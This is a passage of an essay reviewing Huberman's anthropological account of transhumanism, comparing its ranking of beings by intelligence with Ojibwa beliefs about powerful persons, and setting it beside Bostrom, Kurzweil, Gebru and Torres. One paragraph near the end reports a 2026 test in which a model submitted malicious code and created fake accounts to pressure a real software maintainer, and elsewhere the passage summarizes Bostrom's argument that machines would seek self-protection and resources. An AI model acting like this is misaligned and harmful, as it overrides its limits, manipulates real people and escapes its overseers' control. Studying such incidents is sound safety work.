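In her last full chapter, Huberman takes up Marshall Sahlins's argument that people can satisfy their wants by producing much or by desiring little. He thought hunter-gatherers did so by desiring little, which he called the "Zen road" to affluence. They had few possessions but shared what they had, and usually had enough. Huberman acknowledges that critics say he romanticized their lives. She uses his argument mainly to show that plenty depends on how people distribute goods as well as on how much they make.

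Transhumanists prefer to produce more. The engineer K. Eric Drexler expects a "factory in a box", a compact machine that would build goods cheaply and with atomic precision, though he warns that it could wreck jobs and trade. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Ray Kurzweil, trusts the market to spread the benefits, writing that "the world's biggest problems are also the world's biggest business opportunities". He expects billionaire philanthropists and the buying power of the world's poor to help. Huberman objects that Diamandis never questions the economic pyramid. By contrast, the Ju/'hoansi, a hunter-gatherer people of southern Africa, mock any hunter who boasts about the meat he gives away.

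James Hughes, the advocate of "democratic transhumanism", does not trust the market to do this. He and Kevin LaGrandeur fear that machines will displace workers and widen the gap between rich and poor. They propose several remedies:

- a six-hour working day, to share out the remaining jobs
- a universal basic income
- small payments to the public for personal data, which internet companies now collect for free
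- subsidized technology for the poor

In the longer run, they suggest, implants might let people work alongside intelligent machines. Rothblatt expects people to buy their personal data back from companies, whereas Hughes wants companies to pay people for it.

Hughes also says that in his polls, most transhumanists are not libertarians, and more belong to the left than to any other camp. He thinks rich members in Silicon Valley dominate the movement because they have the most resources. If he is right, Huberman's account of transhumanist values as capitalist ones fits the movement's funders and celebrities better than its ordinary members.

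### Profit and cosmic hopes

Huberman warns against explaining the pursuit of mind uploading only by profit. She draws on the anthropologist David Valentine, who argued that market forces alone could not account for the space entrepreneurs he studied, because they also wanted a "radically transformed human social future". Some advocates of uploading have similar hopes. The computer scientist Keith Wiley calls it nearly the most important goal of civilization, since he fears that conscious life might otherwise die out and leave the universe without a purpose. Huberman sees in this a "working alliance between capitalism and cosmology", but she thinks profit matters as much as cosmic hopes to people like Diamandis.

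*The Spirit of Digital Capitalism* (Huberman 2022) turns to businesses that already exist. Huberman asks how digital technologies create new ways to make money, and how entrepreneurs and investors present this as a service to the common good. The book has chapters on prize competitions and on philanthropy by technology billionaires, both of which came up in her account of Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE. Another chapter uses Amazon Go to examine "surveillance capitalism", the business of profiting from data about people's behavior.

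Huberman concludes that the spirit of digital capitalism is "Janus-faced", because it offers people freedom and wealth while subjecting them to surveillance and making their livelihoods less secure. Rothblatt's mindfile would be an extreme case of this, since a company could offer customers a digital afterlife only by recording as much of their lives as possible.

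## What does Huberman say about superintelligence and the Singularity?

Rothblatt's mindclones would have to live alongside machines that had never been human and might be far more intelligent than anyone alive. Huberman discusses these machines in her fifth chapter, "Decoding the Self". She asks what sort of world transhumanists expect, not when superintelligence will arrive or how dangerous it would be. She finds that this world resembles that of the Ojibwa, whom the anthropologist Irving Hallowell studied in the 1930s along the Berens River, in the Lake Winnipeg region.

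Hallowell argued that people act within a "behavioral environment", the world as their culture leads them to perceive it. Two people in the same storm may be in different behavioral environments if one thinks thunder is an electrical discharge and the other thinks someone is causing it. Every behavioral environment includes an idea of what a self is and who else has one.

### Persons among the Ojibwa

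Hallowell reported that the Ojibwa located the person in the soul, the seat of will, feeling, memory and speech. The soul could leave the body, enter another one and live on after death. The body still mattered, and people took care not to leave hair or nail clippings where a sorcerer might find them. Dreams counted as part of a person's life and often mattered more than waking events, because in dreams people met the *pawáganak*, powerful beings who could grant blessings.

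The Ojibwa regarded many beings besides humans as persons, including bears, wind, thunder and the sun. They believed that bears had souls and that people could reason with them. They expected the sun to rise much as one expects a neighbor to keep to his habits, not because a natural law made it rise. They allowed that some other person might interfere, and when something went wrong, they asked who had caused it.

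The Ojibwa ranked persons by power. Some humans were more powerful than others, but any *pawágan* was more powerful than any human. A person showed power by foretelling the future, changing shape while remaining the same person, or making lifeless things behave as if alive. Since powerful persons could do harm as well as good, people sought their favor with respect and gifts, as they did with their neighbors. Hallowell saw a constant undertone of suspicion in this. He thought the Ojibwa often shared what they had as protection against ill will, and he warned against taking their sharing as proof of a nobler nature.

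### Ranking by intelligence

Transhumanists locate the person in the mind. Huberman cites the historian George Makari's account of how Enlightenment thinkers replaced the soul with the mind, which seemed scandalous at the time. Keith Wiley compares a mind to a chess position, which stays the same whether the pieces are wood or stone. If he is right, a mind could pass from one body to another, as a soul could in Ojibwa belief.

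The other features also have counterparts. Transhumanists look after their bodies. Kurzweil, for example, takes 250 supplements a day and several intravenous treatments a week. Virtual worlds serve some of the functions of dreams. William Sims Bainbridge expects people to have many avatars and become "multiplex" personalities, whose selves include each avatar's experiences.

Transhumanists also expect to meet persons who are not human. Rothblatt claims rights for mindclones, and James Hughes would base citizenship on self-awareness and desire, which might admit some machines and some animals with enhanced minds. The idea is old in the movement. Farman quotes Robert Ettinger, the founder of cryonics, who wrote in 1965 that humans might need new standards of conduct towards dolphins, robots and extraterrestrials. Ettinger was following cybernetics, the postwar study of feedback, which described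 thermostats and animals in the same terms. He therefore arrived at other-than-human persons through engineering, and the similar idea in Ojibwa thought developed separately.

Where the Ojibwa asked who was more powerful, Huberman says, transhumanists ask who is more intelligent. She gives several kinds of evidence:

- The Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people $100,000 to leave college and pursue their ideas, accepts about 1 percent of applicants.
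- Transhumanists call their critics "timid" and "unimaginative", and accuse them of belonging to a "deathist" culture.
- They fill their manifestos with quotations from Aristotle, Einstein and other famous thinkers, which Huberman reads as a way to perform intelligence and claim a place in that company.
- Admirers praise Kurzweil for predicting the future and for trying to make computers behave as if they were alive, two of Hallowell's signs of power.

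Much of this would be true of any group of ambitious academics, since universities also turn most applicants away and professors also quote Aristotle. Transhumanists differ in that some of them use intelligence to rank kinds of beings, and even to say what the universe is for. Huberman relies mainly on Kurzweil for this point.

### Kurzweil's six epochs

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. Each one stores and processes information in a new way:

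1. Physics and chemistry, with information in the structure of atoms.
2. Life, with information in DNA.
3. Brains, with information in patterns of neurons.
4. Technology, with information in hardware and software.
5. The merger of human intelligence with technology, which begins with the Singularity.
6. The spread of intelligence through the universe, which will then "wake up".

Kurzweil bases the step from the fourth epoch to the fifth on a comparison between people and computers. He grants that humans are flexible, creative and funny, but says they learn slowly, hold less information and don't always perform at their best. A person who has learned French can't copy it to someone else, whereas a program can pass on a skill at once. He concludes that soon after machines match humans, they will overtake them, and that people will then need to add artificial intelligence to their own to get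 by.

In Kurzweil's sixth epoch, intelligence will turn "dumb" matter into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". Huberman calls this his "eschatology or rather cosmology". "Cosmology" suits it better, because Kurzweil describes the whole course of the universe as well as its last stage. Farman traces the idea to Julian Huxley's 1957 essay, which treats humans as vehicles for something larger. He says later transhumanists took this to its extreme by imagining that humanity would hand the future over to machines.

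Farman and Huberman read Kurzweil differently. Farman cites him among those who think superior machines will make humans obsolete. Huberman points out that Kurzweil, unlike other transhumanists, calls the world after the Singularity "still human" rather than posthuman, because he sees humans as the species that seeks to exceed its limits. Kurzweil's writing supports both readings, since his definition of "human" is broad enough to include a civilization with no living human bodies.

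Huberman observes that Kurzweil treats intelligence as evolution's product, its purpose and the force that drives it. These are very different claims. Biologists can study how intelligence evolved, but no fact about evolution makes intelligence its purpose, and bacteria have thrived without brains. Calling intelligence a force makes the sixth epoch sound like the result of a physical law, but that epoch would depend on what intelligent beings chose to do.

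She also suggests that intelligence has to stay mysterious to keep inspiring people. Kurzweil quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said that each piece of intelligence stops being magical once researchers understand it and becomes "just a computation". Huberman infers that transhumanists like Kurzweil need an object they can never quite grasp, unlike the Ojibwa, who wanted as much power as they could get. On a simpler reading, Brooks may only have been repeating AI researchers' old complaint that people stop counting a task as intelligent as soon as a machine can do it.

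### Will they mean well?

Hallowell contrasted a world of persons with a world of natural laws, and transhumanists firmly believe in natural laws. They hope to master disease, aging and outer space by understanding impersonal forces, which makes them more confident than the Ojibwa were. But Huberman points out that if they succeed in building superintelligence, their descendants will depend on a powerful being whose intentions matter a great deal. Several of the people she quotes already worry about this.

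Nick Bostrom opens his book *Superintelligence* by observing that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He argues that the fate of humans would depend in the same way on a machine that surpassed them in general intelligence. The transhumanist Daryl Nazareth, whose optimism does not extend to creating such machines, wonders how they "will view us".

Others give hopeful answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, wrote a 278-page report in 2001 on how to design a benevolent, or "Friendly," AI. Francis Heylighen of the Global Brain Institute expects superintelligence to spread across all people and devices on the internet rather than reside in one machine. He gives this "global brain" practical versions of God's attributes: it would know what is needed to solve people's problems, be available everywhere, provide any product or service, and aim at the greatest happiness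 of the greatest number. His scenario resembles a religious promise more than any other in the chapter, and he compares the result to a return to Eden.

Elon Musk is the chapter's main pessimist, though he doesn't call himself a transhumanist. He has compared AI to summoning a devil and said that it will very likely destroy humanity. He also complains that AI experts define themselves by their intelligence and so refuse to believe that a machine could be much smarter than they are. Huberman quotes this complaint only as a warning about AI, but it is some of her best evidence that people in these circles rank one another by intellect.

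One of her examples is the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our reality is a simulation run by more intelligent beings, who might switch it off. Kurzweil advises people to be interesting to whoever is watching. Huberman compares this to how the Ojibwa used gifts and respect to win over powerful persons, and suggests that transhumanists may come to care more about gaining the favor of such beings.

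Huberman concludes that the scientific outlook may bring back the kind of world it was supposed to replace. Sociologists since Max Weber have said that science "disenchants" the world by explaining events through calculable forces instead of spirits. Huberman thinks transhumanists could reverse this, because their science "stands to create" surroundings in which personal forces matter more and more. She adds that people who depend on powerful others cannot ignore what those others intend.

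### Testing the parallel

The comparison explains why people who trust in natural law nevertheless talk about machines in terms of friendship, favor and malice, without implying that they are foolish. Huberman also acknowledges that not all transhumanists share Kurzweil's view of the Singularity, and in a note she quotes Bostrom as saying that transhumanism "does not entail technological optimism".

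Her evidence for a growing fear of malevolent persons is thinner. The remark about being interesting is a single piece of advice about a speculative hypothesis. She also cites "Preparing the Defenses", a section of Kurzweil's book that recommends much more spending on defensive technologies, but that section covers the dangers of genetics and nanotechnology as well as robotics. An engineered virus has no intentions, so wanting protection from one has little to do with other-than-human persons.

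The larger difficulty is that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on malice. Humans have endangered gorillas without hating them, mostly by wanting the same land. Later in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that machines with very different goals would still have reason to protect themselves and acquire resources. A machine with a harmless-sounding goal might therefore take what people need to live. Huberman quotes the gorilla comparison but leaves out these two steps. In his 2001 report, Yudkowsky also warns readers against assuming that an AI would feel resentment or seek revenge as a human might. Both men are concerned with what a machine would do and think it is a mistake to imagine it as being like a human.

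Bostrom's premises conflict with Kurzweil's. Kurzweil sees intelligence as the purpose of the universe, so more of it should be good, whereas Bostrom thinks intelligence can serve any goal, so more of it may be disastrous. Huberman places both men in one behavioral environment, which is a reasonable way to describe a milieu whose members read and answer each other. But it could mislead readers into dismissing Bostrom's gorilla argument because Kurzweil's waking universe seems odd. Someone could reject all six of Kurzweil's epochs and still think Bostrom is right. Yudkowsky has moved a long way from the hopes Huberman reports, and now argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone.

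As with the Tallensi and uploading, the likeness to the Ojibwa may explain why a belief appeals to people, but it doesn't make Bostrom's two steps any stronger or weaker. Observers can also check a machine in ways they can't check a *pawágan*, because engineers can open the machine up and run it again under changed conditions.

They have begun to do so, because the question of machine intentions now concerns existing systems. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting it. The incident caused no real-world harm. The testers had left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, and the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according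 to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

### Beside the critics who pass judgment

Other writers on the Singularity try to show that its believers are wrong or dangerous. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres do so in a 2024 paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle, which consists of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series on eugenics, according to *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Truthdig's transcript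 of an event with both of them.

Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most of what human minds do. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute Gebru founded, gives their answer: the values behind this goal go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes the argument that transhumanism belongs to a second wave of eugenics, in which technologies such as genetic engineering replace controls on who may have children. Gebru and Torres say the old prejudices survive among people who build AI, and that talk of safety and of benefiting humanity helps companies escape responsibility for present harms.

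Huberman published her book before the acronym TESCREAL existed. She does mention the charge of eugenics, which Anders Sandberg answers in his defense of morphological freedom, and she thinks transhumanists sincerely oppose coercion. Gebru and Torres would probably find her treatment of the charge too gentle.

The two approaches also rest on different evidence. Gebru and Torres trace where ideas came from, so they have to show that the ideas passed from one group to another. Farman provides one link when he writes of Huxley's eugenicist visions. Huberman needs no such link because she compares peoples who had no contact. Neither method can settle whether a belief is true, since an idea can be true despite having a bad origin or resembling another people's beliefs. Gebru and Torres make a stronger argument when they point to harm that AI systems are doing now.

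Gebru and Torres also share a weakness with Huberman. As Globaia explains in *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, their scheme puts Kurzweil and Yudkowsky together under singularitarianism, although Kurzweil expects the merger with machines to be humanity's triumph and Yudkowsky expects the machines to end humanity. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether a label that covers such loosely connected beliefs is informative. Huberman's chapter could help Gebru and Torres somewhat here, since she describes how optimists and pessimists both habitually rank beings by intelligence. Her Ojibwa material shows that people can rank persons in another way, which suggests that the habit is a choice.

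Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, attacks the forecasts themselves in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that the exponential trends Kurzweil relies on cannot go on forever, and that plans to upload minds or settle space face obstacles their supporters dismiss. Huberman could help Becker explain why the forecasts attract people who know a good deal of science, but nothing in her chapter would help him show that the forecasts are false.

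Singularitarians could also use Huberman's work, because she treats concern about the intentions of powerful beings as a result of depending on them. They couldn't cite it as support for their predictions, because she never assesses them.

Huberman differs most sharply from Gebru and Torres over who the powerful persons are. In her fifth chapter they are future machines, and the people who build them appear mostly as worried onlookers. Gebru and Torres focus on the companies and investors who already have power over others. The Ojibwa whom Hallowell described asked who had caused every misfortune, so they might have found it more natural to start with those companies and investors.
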